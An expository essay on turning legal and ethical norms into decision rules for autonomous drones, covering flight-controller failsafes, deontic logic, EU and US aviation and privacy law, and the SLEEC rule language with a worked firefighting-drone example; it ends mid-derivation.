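# Encoding legal and ethical constraints with competing priorities in the decision rules of autonomous drones

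## What a drone's decision rules are and why they conflict

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that manages some or all of its flight without a person at the controls. Its decision rules are the part of its software that limits how it may carry out a task. They set how close it may come to people, when it must give way to another aircraft, when it may record video, and when it must stop the task and land. Each rule translates a norm into a form a machine can apply. A norm is a legal, ethical or social demand on behaviour that people state in ordinary language, such as "do not film people without warning them". The rule usually has a trigger (the camera switches on), a condition (someone is nearby) and a required or forbidden response (sound an alarm).

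A drone's rules come from aviation regulators, privacy law, the people under the flight path and whoever ordered the flight. Most of the time the drone can satisfy every rule. Rules conflict when two or more apply and the drone cannot obey them all. Because there is no pilot on board to improvise, someone has to decide beforehand what the drone should do in a conflict.

### Where the rules act

The flight controller is the lowest layer of a drone's software and keeps the aircraft stable. PX4 and ArduPilot are two of the most widely used open-source flight controllers (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*). In PX4, an estimator combines sensor readings into an estimate of the aircraft's state, such as its tilt. A controller compares that estimate with a target and computes a correction, which a mixer converts into commands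 for individual motors. This loop contains no information about bystanders or fires.

The flight controller also keeps the aircraft in one of several modes, such as take-off, hold, mission or return to launch. As *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) explains, the mode determines how the aircraft responds to commands and sensor data. The mode changes on an operator's command or through a failsafe, an automatic reaction to trouble such as a low battery or a lost radio link. In mission mode, the autopilot follows an ordered list of waypoints.

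Sensing and mission planning usually run above this level, often on a second computer that the PX4 documentation calls a companion or mission computer. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which perception software interprets data from cameras, lidar and radar, and planning software uses the result to choose a path. Some recent designs use a language model for part of the planning. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), the model interprets an operator's instructions and puts the steps of a task in order, while the autopilot continues to stabilise the aircraft hundreds of times a second and run its own failsafes.

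The rule layer sits between planning and flight control, where it can block or change an action before the aircraft carries it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist working on autonomous weapons, proposed an earlier version called an "ethical governor", which *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes as a component that checks a plan before execution and prohibits it if it violates a prescribed constraint. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar layer for a care robot. The software wraps around the robot's existing control system, monitors it and corrects it when it is about to leave the permitted range. Its rules limit how the robot acts but don't set its goals. On a drone, the planner might choose to inspect the north wall of a building, and the rule layer would determine whether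 the camera may be on during the approach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the designer has to pick the rules in advance, so a situation that nobody anticipated may have no rule to cover it.

Failsafes are also rules, but many of them run in the flight controller, below the rule layer, and the two levels can interfere with each other. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a developer who sets the mission software to react after 20 seconds without a signal and the PX4 autopilot after 60, so that the mission software has time to recover before the autopilot takes over. If the figures were reversed, the mission software would react too late. They also describe a 2020 accident in which a drone automatically switched to a cruder flight mode because its GPS and compass signals were unreliable. The operator did not notice at first and lost control,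 and the drone crashed.

### A firefighting drone

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with three jobs. It looks for a possible fire at a warehouse with a thermal camera, locates the fire with a depth camera and sends video of the building to a human operator, and sprays water to contain the fire until the brigade arrives. The drone can also sound an alarm through a loudspeaker and fly itself home. It monitors its battery, the air temperature and the wind, and uses vision software to detect whether a person is nearby. That person may be a firefighter, an operator or a bystander, meaning someone near the flight who has no part in the operation and has not agreed to it. The drone is a design used to test the paper's methods, but none of its equipment is unusual.

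Rules that are each sensible alone can conflict. Suppose an operator switches the camera on while someone is standing near the warehouse. One of the paper's sample rules requires the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds, because a later warning would come after the recording had already intruded on that person. Once the alarm sounds, another rule forbids flying home for five minutes, because operators may be there and the drone should not approach them with the alarm going. If the battery then runs critically low, a further rule requires the drone to fly home. That rule sets no deadline, so the drone could obey both by waiting out the five minutes, but its battery may not last that long. A different sample rule treats the nearby person as a reason *not* to sound the alarm, because a loud noise beside a firefighter is antisocial. It has the drone fly home instead, which takes it away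 from the fire it was sent to find. Above 35 °C, that same rule requires nothing, because such heat suggests a fire and the drone may then film without restriction.

A drone's rules conflict partly because it has one battery and can be in only one place at a time, and partly because of how people write the rules. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) trace many such problems to the fact that ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users each contribute rules from their own expertise.

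### Obligations, constraints and exceptions

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, gives exact meanings to the words in these rules. The usual scheme, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes obligation as basic and writes O p for "it is obligatory that p". An act p is forbidden when O ¬p holds (not doing it is obligatory) and permitted when O ¬p does not hold. The firefighting drone is obliged to warn a person it films, forbidden to fly home while the alarm is fresh, and permitted to film freely near a fire.

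Standard deontic logic also contains the axiom O p → ¬O ¬p, under which obligations never conflict. Let h stand for "fly home now", and take the case where the battery cannot last. The battery rule yields O h and the alarm rule yields O ¬h. By the axiom, O h implies ¬O ¬h, which contradicts O ¬h. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the drone would be obliged to do everything. A designer using this logic therefore has to remove the conflict first by deciding which rule takes priority.

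That decision starts with how firmly each rule binds. The drone can never break a hard constraint, such as a ban on entering airspace that the authorities have closed for a crewed water bomber. It may break a soft constraint, such as keeping bystanders out of the video if it can locate the fire without filming them, when every alternative is worse by the chosen ranking. Nallur sees certainty as the attraction of hard constraints, because if the system can satisfy the constraint, the bad state will never occur. But if every rule is hard, the drone will sooner or later have no permitted action. Hovering in place doesn't avoid this problem, because it is also an action and it drains the battery.

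For choosing between rules, designers have several devices, and it pays to keep them apart.

| Device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | A standing ranking of rules settles which one gives way | The safety of people below outranks bystander privacy on every flight |
| Defeater | An "unless" clause inside a rule cancels or replaces its response | Warn anyone nearby when filming starts, unless the heat suggests a fire |
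| Override | A command, emergency condition or safety monitor outside the rule suspends it | The operator switches to manual control in mid-mission |

A priority order is total if it ranks every pair of rules and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. A total order settles even conflicts that nobody foresaw, because it depends only on where the two rules rank. A defeater, which is an exception written into a rule, covers only the circumstances its author thought of, but it can draw finer distinctions. For example, a privacy rule can give way to a fire without giving way to everything labelled safety. If a rule has several defeaters, they need an order of their own. In De Sanctis and colleagues' version, the last clause whose condition holds prevails over the earlier ones. An override can suspend good rules as well as bad ones.

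Real autopilots combine these devices. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page on emergency behaviour, most failsafes make the aircraft hold for a set time before acting, so that the operator can notice and intervene. If several trigger together, the autopilot takes the most severe action. In order of increasing severity, the actions are warning, holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors and terminating the flight. This ranking is based on how drastic each action is, not on whose interests are at stake. When one failsafe calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands where it is, even if returning would have been safer for the people below.

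### Dubot's eight rules

Dubot, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proposed a "dronoethics", an applied ethics for uncrewed aircraft, in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012). Dubot started from the Rules of the Air, which regulate how aircraft manoeuvre, communicate and give way to one another, and from the performance goals of air traffic management. Neither fitted drones exactly. For instance, losing an uncrewed aircraft need not kill anyone, so a controlled crash can be the right choice. The resulting draft has eight rules, most of them with exceptions.

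| Rule | What the drone must do | Gives way to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not injure people, nor let them be injured without using its means of prevention | – |
| 2 | Stay in contact with authorised personnel and obey their orders | 1 |
| 3 | Protect itself and other property | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Behave predictably, by its route or pre-programmed alternatives | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Follow right-of-way, emergency and interception procedures | 1, 2, 3 |
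| 6 | Know its identity and status and indicate them honestly | – |
| 7 | Not significantly degrade the air traffic system | 1, 2, 3 |
| 8 | Keep a complete trace of its actions | – |

The rules' exceptions put them in only a partial order, despite the numbering. The first three rules override both predictability (rule 4) and right of way (rule 5), but neither of those two overrides the other. If a drone can give way to another aircraft only by leaving every pre-programmed route, the rules don't determine whether it should give way or stay on a route.

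Dubot described other conflicts. An operator's order may contradict onboard sensors that indicate a coming collision. A drone with the right of way should hold its course, but may have to swerve to save itself if the other aircraft does not yield. In the worst case Dubot imagined, a drone dodges a fast-approaching crewed aircraft by cutting across another drone's right of way, and risks its own destruction to spare the people on board. Other airspace users might learn to take advantage of drones that give way.

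Dubot also sketched a simpler set of three rules: obey authorised people, do not endanger persons or property, and be predictable. Obedience comes first because Dubot reasoned that the public would accept autonomous flight more easily if a human order could override any other decision. This order of priority reverses the answer to the collision case, since the drone would have to follow the mistaken order. It is also hard to reconcile with Dubot's statement in the same paper that safety is always aviation's highest priority and not open to trade-offs. Neither set includes privacy, which Dubot left to designers and operators. The firefighting drone's own rules still need to cover it, because whether the camera intrudes on anyone depends on who is standing by the warehouse.

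### Hard and soft ethics

Writers on drones also use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft *ethics*, which is separate from the distinction between hard and soft constraints. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that makes, shapes or challenges the law. Hard ethics can require an act that the law forbids, such as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation.

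Engineers have since changed what the terms mean. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) apply hard and soft ethics to an environmental monitoring drone and use "hard ethics" for the legal and safety limits themselves. Soft ethics covers the choices within those limits, where the drone weighs data quality against privacy and disturbance to wildlife. Acceptable trade-offs vary with the season, the place and the community, so Autili and colleagues argue that drones should negotiate them during operation instead of having them fixed at design time. They propose this as a research agenda and do not yet have a working system.

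The engineers' version is convenient for sorting norms, but hard and soft constraints don't correspond exactly to legal and ethical norms. Dubot notes that the Rules of the Air let a pilot depart from them in the interest of safety, so a faithful encoding would make some legal rules soft. Privacy is not wholly a soft constraint either. Getir Yaman and colleagues point out that footage of bystanders can raise legal concerns as well as ethical ones. A designer has to decide for each norm, whatever its source, whether the drone may ever break it.

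### How the field developed

Research on the subject began with aviation law. In 2011 computer scientists checked a model of drone software against some of the Rules of the Air, and Dubot's proposal followed a year later. Between 2013 and 2016 Louise Dennis and colleagues developed software for an uncrewed aircraft that ranks ethical principles and, when every available plan breaks one, picks the "least unethical" plan. The researchers chose the values themselves. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which looks back at work of this kind, acknowledges that one verification exercise showed that the software followed the chosen ethical preferences, but not whether stakeholders shared them. From 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues addressed that gap with a method for drawing up rules with lawyers, ethicists and other stakeholders, and the firefighting drone's rules come from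 this work. Calinescu and colleagues have since extended the method into a five-stage process that runs from listing a machine's capabilities to verifying its behaviour. If the stakeholders cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, the process stops and the developers do not build the machine.

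## Listing the laws and duties that bind the drone

Before anyone can write a drone's rules, someone has to list the norms behind them. Each entry in this inventory gives a norm's source, its strength (hard or soft constraint) and its exceptions. It should also record who owes the duty, because no law binds a drone directly. Aviation law binds the operator (the person or company that runs the drone) and the remote pilot. Data protection law binds the controller, who decides why and how to use people's data. The drone's rules help these people meet their obligations, and a manufacturer that gets the rules wrong can put its customers in breach.

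Suppose a private company owns the warehouse, which is in an EU country, and keeps the firefighting drone there on standby. Ownership affects which aviation law applies, because EU aviation law does not cover firefighting flights that a public body carries out under a state's control, according to *FAQ n.19236* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If the fire brigade owned the drone, national law would govern the flight unless the country had chosen to apply the EU rules. Lithuania did so for firefighting in January 2020, according to EASA's *List of Active Article 2(6) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2025). The exclusion concerns only aviation law, so data protection law would generally still apply to the brigade's video.

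### Aviation law in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, and drop nothing. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying people. Most others fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must usually assess the risks and obtain authorisation from the national aviation authority. The firefighting drone sprays water, so it belongs in the specific category.

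Autonomous flights also fall outside the open category. EASA's *FAQ n.116449* (2020) explains that they need more thorough verification than that category provides for. Under the regulation, a flight is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone that plans its own route does not qualify while someone can still take over. EASA's page uses a different test, whether the drone can handle unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. The inventory should follow the regulation's definition because the regulation is the binding text.

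The regulation's term "uninvolved persons" covers more than bystanders. It includes anyone who is not taking part in the operation or who does not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A firefighter who reaches the warehouse without a briefing on the drone is therefore an uninvolved person.

During a flight in the specific category, the pilot must keep to the authorisation, avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and end the flight when continuing may endanger people, animals, the environment or property. The pilot must also stay away from an ongoing emergency response unless the emergency services give permission. The firefighting drone may therefore start spraying before the fire brigade arrives, but after that it needs the brigade's permission to stay. The warehouse company would do well to arrange this permission in advance.

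Countries can restrict drones in particular zones for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment, and must publish the zones in a common digital format. This is one of the few norms that a rule writer receives in machine-readable form, whereas an authorisation is an ordinary document. EASA's guidance in *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* distinguishes a "precise" authorisation, for known locations, from a "generic" one, for any location that meets stated conditions. According to the guidance, operators find it easier to comply when the conditions are unambiguous, and the same is true of software. The conditions come from the operator's risk assessment, which must aim for a level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. Many operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment method for this, and EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) added guidance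 on version 2.5 of it.

To obtain an authorisation, the operator must also state that the flight will comply with privacy, data protection and environmental law. On EASA's application form, this statement is one line of a signed declaration, so an authorisation does not show that the aviation authority has examined the drone's rules for using its camera.

### Aviation law in the United States

The US federal regulation *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR, 2016) covers most civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight. The drone must yield to all other aircraft, and it may not fly over people unless they are taking part or have adequate shelter, or unless the flight meets the requirements of one of four special categories.

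The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive some of these rules for an operator who shows that a flight would be safe. Whether a rule can be waived roughly indicates how firm it is. The FAA can waive the rules on line of sight, yielding and flight over people, but not the bans on reckless operation and on creating a collision hazard.

A warehouse drone that takes off at night with nobody watching would need a waiver from the line-of-sight rule. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS, describes this restriction as a significant limitation during disasters. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace case-by-case waivers with a standing framework for such flights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists public safety among the uses the rule would cover. The FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by presidential order (DroneXL, 2026), and a deadline set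 by Congress falls on 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. Part 107 and its waivers therefore still apply.

The most disputed part of the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. A developer could avoid the issue by making the drone always yield. This would probably remain lawful, but it could confuse a pilot who is also trying to give way.

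### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation handles information about an identifiable person. The European Union's *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017) prints the articles beside the recitals, which explain the law but create no duties. Transmitting information counts as handling it, so the regulation covers live video of a recognisable person even if nobody records it. It may not cover a thermal image that shows a person only as a warm blur, provided nobody can work out who it is. This is a good reason for the firefighting drone to search with its thermal camera first.

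The controller needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is rarely practical from the air. Another basis covers processing "necessary in order to protect the vital interests" of the person concerned or of someone else. It suits a search for a worker trapped in the warehouse but is poorly suited to filming passers-by on the pavement. When footage of one person is used to protect another, recital 46 in principle reserves this basis for cases where no other clearly applies. The warehouse company would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, a basis that fails if the interests or rights of the people in the video outweigh the company's. A public fire brigade cannot use that basis for its official work and would normally rely on its public task.

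A controller with a lawful basis still has other duties. The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and a fire does not automatically exempt the controller from it. One of Getir Yaman and colleagues' sample rules lets the drone film without restriction above 35 °C, which is more than the GDPR allows. The heat may justify filming the warehouse, but not people queuing across the street.

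Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, applies from when the controller chooses the equipment and software. The default settings must limit collection to what each purpose requires. On the firefighting drone, this could mean keeping the camera off during the flight to the building and blurring faces before transmission.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Regulation 2019/947 repeats this duty, so an operator who skips a required assessment also breaks aviation law. The assessment should also give the rule writer the reasons for each camera rule.

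Article 13 requires the controller to tell people who is collecting their data and why. The drone's alarm might draw attention to the camera but does not convey either fact. A loudspeaker message or a sign at the gate would be more informative.

These provisions may change. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the GDPR, shows amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Each entry in the inventory should include the date of the text it relies on.

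The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and Part 107's operating rules do not mention privacy or filming. The limits on filming come mostly from state statutes and from court decisions on intrusion, so a designer has to check the law in each state where the drone will fly. A manufacturer could apply the GDPR's standards everywhere to avoid writing several sets of camera rules. In much of the US, however, some of those rules would be the manufacturer's ethical choices rather than legal duties, and the inventory should label them as ethical choices.

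### Emergency exceptions and who may use them

Aviation law already lets pilots break flight rules in an emergency. Under section 107.21 of the US rules, the remote pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight, "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent necessary" to deal with an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. Pilots of crewed aircraft have almost the same power under the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*.

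The FAA originally planned not to allow drone pilots to break its rules in an emergency. It reasoned, in a passage that Rupprecht Law reproduces, that a small drone is so manoeuvrable and easy to land that the pilot could deal with an emergency by landing promptly, without breaking any rule. The final rule allows pilots to deviate. The FAA's original argument works well over an empty field, but is weaker when the only landing places within reach are a crowded street and a burning roof.

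The EU's rules of the air, Regulation 923/2012, apply to drones in the specific category as well as to crewed aircraft. Point SERA.2010 allows the pilot in command to depart from these rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".

Both exceptions are narrow. The American one covers only Part 107, so it is no defence to a claim under a state's privacy law. The European one covers the rules of the air and, as worded, does not extend to the conditions of a drone's authorisation, let alone the GDPR. The American clause also requires an emergency *in flight*. A warehouse fire is an emergency on the ground, so a pilot whose drone is not in trouble would have a weak case for breaking flight rules just to fight the fire better.

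Both clauses give the permission to a pilot, which leaves open how it applies when software makes the decisions. Part 107 requires a remote pilot in command who is able to direct the drone. If the software departs from a rule by itself, it does so under the authority of a person who may not know about it. EU law allows flights in which no pilot can intervene, but the operator must then allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks. The provision singles out duties such as avoiding collisions and ending a dangerous flight, but it does not mention the discretion to break rules.

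EASA's draft guidance, *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, excludes from "autonomous operation" any phase in which the pilot can no longer intervene after emergency procedures begin. On this reading, a piloted flight does not become legally autonomous when the drone starts handling an emergency alone.

On a cautious interpretation, software has no discretion to break flight rules. A designer can get much the same result by including emergency behaviour in the procedures that the aviation authority approves. If the approved procedure for a critical battery is to leave the planned route and land in the car park, the drone complies with its authorisation by doing so. Any technical override that suspends a flight rule needs similar approval, or a person with the authority to use it.

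### Higher, more specific and later law

When laws contradict each other, lawyers traditionally apply three maxims. Higher law prevails over lower law (*lex superior*), specific law over general law (*lex specialis*), and later law over earlier law (*lex posterior*). Lawyers usually apply the maxims in that order, so the comparison is roughly lexicographic, and the date matters only if rank and specificity have not resolved the conflict.

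EU law now gives a fairly clear answer to Dubot's question about a drone that has the right of way. Suppose the firefighting drone and a small aeroplane are converging at the same height in European airspace, with the drone on the aeroplane's right. Under the rules of the air, the aeroplane must give way and the drone must hold its heading and speed. Under Regulation 2019/947, however, the drone's pilot must avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft. Both texts are implementing regulations of the European Commission, so they have equal rank, but the 2019 regulation is later than the 2012 rules of the air and more specific, since it applies only to drones. The drone should therefore move aside if there is a risk of collision. Point SERA.3201 of the rules of the air supports this answer, because it preserves every pilot's responsibility to avert a collision.

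Some regulations specify which rule prevails in a conflict. Part 107's definitions prevail over the FAA's general definitions. When an aircraft registered in the EU flies abroad, local rules override any EU rules of the air that conflict with them.

The maxims do not rank every pair of norms. The GDPR governs data and Regulation 2019/947 governs flight, and neither is a special case of the other. The maxims also deal with texts that contradict each other, whereas most of the drone's conflicts come from its circumstances. The aim of putting out a fire conflicts with the duty to limit filming only in some situations, such as when people are standing in front of the flames. The maxims cannot settle which takes priority then, because both norms are valid.

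### Fixed rankings and proportionality

The law sometimes handles conflicts of this kind with a fixed ranking, so nobody has to decide whose flight is more important. When aircraft converge, point SERA.3210 requires powered aeroplanes to give way to airships, airships to sailplanes, and sailplanes to balloons. Powered aircraft must also give way to aircraft towing something.

Even this short list is awkward to encode. Read literally, it requires an airship to give way to an aeroplane towing a banner, because the airship has engines, but it also requires the aeroplane to give way to the airship. In practice both pilots would probably turn away, but a program that stored the list as a priority order would have to rank each aircraft above the other.

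Privacy law relies more on balancing. Recital 4 of the GDPR explains that data protection is not an absolute right, and that it has to be balanced against other fundamental rights under the principle of proportionality. In its common form, the test has four steps:

1. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim.
2. It must help to achieve that aim.
3. No less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. The remaining intrusion must not be excessive compared with the benefit.

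Locating a warehouse fire is a legitimate aim, and video helps. If the thermal camera could locate the fire just as well, filming people's faces would fail the third step. If only video can locate it, someone has to compare the benefit with the intrusion. Catching one pedestrian on camera for three seconds is easier to justify than filming a school playground for ten minutes.

The third step is fairly easy to formalise. Let B(a) be the benefit of action a, and I(a) its intrusion. Action a fails this step if another available action b has B(b) ≥ B(a) and I(b) < I(a). The drone needs only to rank its options by benefit and, separately, by intrusion. The fourth step is harder because it compares benefit with intrusion, and the law provides no common scale for them.

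If the drone used a fixed ranking with safety above privacy, even a tiny safety gain would justify filming the playground. Such a ranking is predictable and easy to test, but it ignores how much is at stake on each side. Proportionality weighs those stakes, but two careful people may reach different answers, and the drone may have only seconds to decide. A reasonable compromise is for people to do the balancing in advance, as part of the impact assessment, and give the drone fixed rules for the situations they considered. Those rules may not suit situations they missed.

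### Duties that the law leaves open

The law covers some duties only in outline. Regulation 2019/947 requires operators in the specific category to give their pilots guidelines for minimising nuisances, including noise, to people and animals. The provision sets no decibel limit and no test for when an alarm is worth the disturbance. The duty to end a flight that may endanger animals does not clearly cover a drone that frightens birds without putting them at risk. Part 107's operating rules do not mention noise or wildlife. The operator has to fill these gaps with local knowledge, such as where and in which months birds nest.

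There is even less law on dignity. If the drone hovers over an injured person, the GDPR governs the images but not the hovering, and neither Regulation 2019/947 nor Part 107 requires a respectful distance. A designer could add such a rule, with an exception for when the drone is helping. It would be an ethical norm, like the sample rule against sounding the alarm beside a firefighter, and the people it affects should have a say in how strong it is.

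Duties that the law does not impose, such as limiting noise, belong in the inventory, labeled as separate from law. Without a duty to limit noise, the drone will make as much noise as its other rules allow. The label matters because a later engineer may be afraid to change a duty recorded as a legal requirement.

### An inventory for the firefighting drone

The entries below assume the warehouse company flies the drone in the EU's specific category. "UAS.SPEC" refers to points in the annex to Regulation 2019/947, and "SERA" to points in the rules of the air.

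| Norm | Source | Strength | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft | UAS.SPEC.060(3)(b) | Hard | None |
| 2. End the flight when continuing may endanger people, animals, the environment or property | UAS.SPEC.060(3)(b) | Hard, above a threshold that the designer has to set | None |
| 3. Stay within the authorisation and obey the limits of published zones | UAS.SPEC.060(3)(a) and (c) | Hard | Any that the authorisation or the zone's rules contain |
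| 4. Keep away from an ongoing emergency response | UAS.SPEC.060(3)(e) | Hard | Permission from the emergency services |
| 5. Follow the right-of-way rules | SERA.3210 | Soft | When departing from them is absolutely necessary for safety |
| 6. Film identifiable people only on a lawful basis, and no more than the purpose requires | GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | Hard | No general exception for emergencies, although one may supply the lawful basis |
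| 7. Tell people who is filming them and why | GDPR, Article 13 | Hard for the company, which can use signs as well as the drone | People who already have the information |
| 8. Limit noise, and keep a respectful distance from casualties | UAS.SPEC.050(1)(a)(v) for noise; ethics for distance | Soft | Urgent warnings and rescue |

The strengths are a designer's judgements, because the legal texts do not use the terms "hard" and "soft". Entry 2 needs a threshold because almost any flight may endanger someone, so a literal reading would prohibit nearly all flights.

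The inventory also helps with the earlier conflict between the battery and the alarm. If the drone is about to lose power above people, entry 2 requires it to end the flight, though not necessarily by flying home. No entry requires the five-minute wait after the alarm, so the designer can shorten it or add an exception for a low battery without breaking any law on the list.

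## Writing each norm as a rule a machine can apply

Entry 7 of the inventory requires the warehouse company to tell people who is filming them and why. Before a drone can apply this requirement, someone has to decide what counts as telling people, how soon it must happen and which equipment will do it.

### From principle to rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how a team can get from a broad principle, such as respect for privacy, to a rule for one machine in one setting. Calinescu and colleagues use this method in the second of their five stages, after the developers have listed the machine's capabilities, meaning the relevant things it can sense or do. The firefighting drone's rule about warnings could come about like this:

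| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect the privacy of bystanders |
| Proxy | Warn people when filming starts |
| Capabilities | Detect a person nearby; sound an alarm |
| Rule | When the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm |

In this method, a proxy can be an action as well as a measurement. For example, Calinescu and colleagues treat obtaining a user's assent as a proxy for respecting that user's autonomy, and a care robot can detect assent through voice recognition. If the team decides that the drone's alarm conveys too little information and that a spoken message is necessary, it has to go back and add speech to the list of capabilities. The care robot's developers added a "remind later" function for a similar reason.

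The principles come from law, professional codes and moral philosophy. Townsend and colleagues start with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, which include benevolence, justice and not harming others. Ross did not rank these duties, so the team has to work out which one gives way when they conflict. For each rule, it writes a simple version, asks stakeholders what could go wrong, adds exceptions to deal with their concerns, and repeats until nobody raises a new concern. One care-robot rule ended up with two layers of exceptions. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway.

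*Normative conflict resolution* adds a "decision ladder". The team uses stakeholders' input to map a choice on the ladder, then writes the exceptions. In the paper's example, a care robot giving medication has to balance respect for human autonomy against the prevention of harm, and what it should do depends on how urgent the medication is.

Townsend and colleagues accept that stakeholders may never agree about some conflicts. They also warn that a set of privacy rules may cover only part of what privacy means. A drone could obey every rule about its camera and still unsettle someone by hovering outside a bedroom window with the camera off.

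### The SLEEC language

Getir Yaman and colleagues wrote the firefighting drone's rules in a small language called SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design it. They preferred its "unless" clauses to alternatives such as the if-then-else statements of ordinary programming, because "unless" made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

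A SLEEC file begins with definitions. An *event* happens at a moment in time, such as `CameraStart` or `BatteryCritical`. A *measure* is a value that the drone can read at any time, such as `personNearby` (true or false), `temperature` (a number) or `windSpeed` (light, moderate or strong). The rules can refer only to what the definitions contain. The firefighting drone's definitions have no event for switching the camera off, so none of its rules can require the drone to switch it off.

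The paper's four sample rules look like this:

| Rule | In SLEEC | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm` | Warn anyone nearby when filming starts |
| 2 | `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds` | Give that warning within two seconds |
| 3 | `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes` | Do not fly home for five minutes after the alarm |
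| 4 | `when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35` | Sound the alarm when filming starts, but go home instead if someone is nearby, and ignore this rule above 35 °C |

Rule 1 sets no deadline, so an alarm an hour later would satisfy it. Rule 2 sets one, which makes Rule 1 redundant. In Rule 3, "within" specifies how long a ban lasts instead of a deadline.

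Getir Yaman and colleagues define each rule's exact meaning in tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. Every rule follows the same cycle. It requires nothing until its trigger event occurs. The software then reads the measures immediately, checks the condition and, if it holds, determines the response. Once the drone has responded, the cycle restarts.

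Because of this cycle, Rules 1 and 2 require nothing if nobody is nearby when the camera starts, even if someone walks into view a minute later. To protect that person, the designer would need another event, such as `PersonAppears`, and a rule that responds to it.

### Rule 4 and the meaning of "unless"

Rule 4 has two defeaters, so there are four cases when the camera starts:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What Rule 4 requires |
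|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

SLEEC treats each "unless" as an exception to everything before it, including earlier exceptions, so the last "unless" whose condition is true decides the response. In effect, the software checks the temperature clause first, and the clause about people matters only at 35 °C or below. If the two clauses were swapped, a drone that began filming a burning warehouse with someone outside would have to leave the fire.

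Writing out the cases also shows that, at 35 °C or below, Rule 4 oddly requires an alarm only when the drone has detected nobody who could hear it.

The temperature clause cancels only what Rule 4 requires. Rule 2 has no such clause, so the drone must still warn anyone nearby above 35 °C. To lift every restriction on filming above that temperature, a designer has to add the exception to each rule that imposes one.

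Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, examine what "unless" means and translate SLEEC rules into classical logic. In one of their examples, Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. This suggests that she will miss it if she is there, but does not strictly imply it, since she might attend remotely. They therefore interpret "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", or ¬B → A. On this interpretation, an exception only cancels the normal response. If the drone should do something else, the rule has to specify it.

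To apply their translation to Rule 4, let c mean that the camera starts, p that a person is nearby and h that the temperature is above 35 °C. Let A be an obligation to sound the alarm, and G an obligation to go home. The result is:

(c ∧ ¬p → A) ∧ (c ∧ p ∧ ¬h → G)

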